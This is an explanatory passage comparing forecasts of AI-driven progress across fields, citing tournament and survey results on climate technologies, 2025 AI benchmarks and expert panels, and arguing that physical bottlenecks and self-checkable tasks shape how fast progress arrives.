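Forecasters who compare fields tend to expect advances to come sooner in those with fewer physical bottlenecks. Epoch AI thinks software and mathematics are particularly likely to benefit from AI by 2030 because they have fewer experimental bottlenecks. It also expects more early-stage molecular biology and better weather prediction methods by then, but is less willing to give dates for anything that needs trials.

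The best comparison of scored forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

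The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives figures for two of the climate questions.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

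The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high. Both technologies need large plants, so these errors are in the direction we would expect if forecasters underestimate physical bottlenecks. But subsidies and energy prices also affect both technologies, and the questions were about cost and wide use, not first demonstrations. Two technologies are also far too few to establish a pattern.

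Forecasts for digital tasks have been more accurate over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with the year's results. The median forecast for the FrontierMath problems was 40 per cent, and the best system scored 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. These results don't show whether forecasters can predict the order in which physical technologies will arrive.

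Over longer periods, even forecasts about mathematics have been poor. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Clay Institute million-dollar problem by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, AI did this about 14 years before the deadline. One early success doesn't refute a 60 per cent forecast, but most of the panel presumably expected it to take longer.

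The same panel, known as LEAP, also compares fields by asking what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will involve AI in 2030, and what share of sales of recently approved American drugs will come from AI-discovered ones in 2027, 2030 and 2040. The answers will show how widely each field has adopted AI, which could differ a lot from the order in which new technologies arrive, because researchers in a field could use AI in every paper and still be waiting for experiments.

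An older survey gave an order that later events contradicted. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues, who also ran the later survey, asked AI researchers when machines would match people at various tasks. The median answer was about six years for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, and more than thirty for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. Ten years later, AI systems were proving open problems, which is surely harder than the Putnam, while humanoid robots were still clumsy with cloth. The respondents may have ranked the tasks partly by how hard people find them. A better guide would have been whether a computer could practise the task easily and check its own answers.
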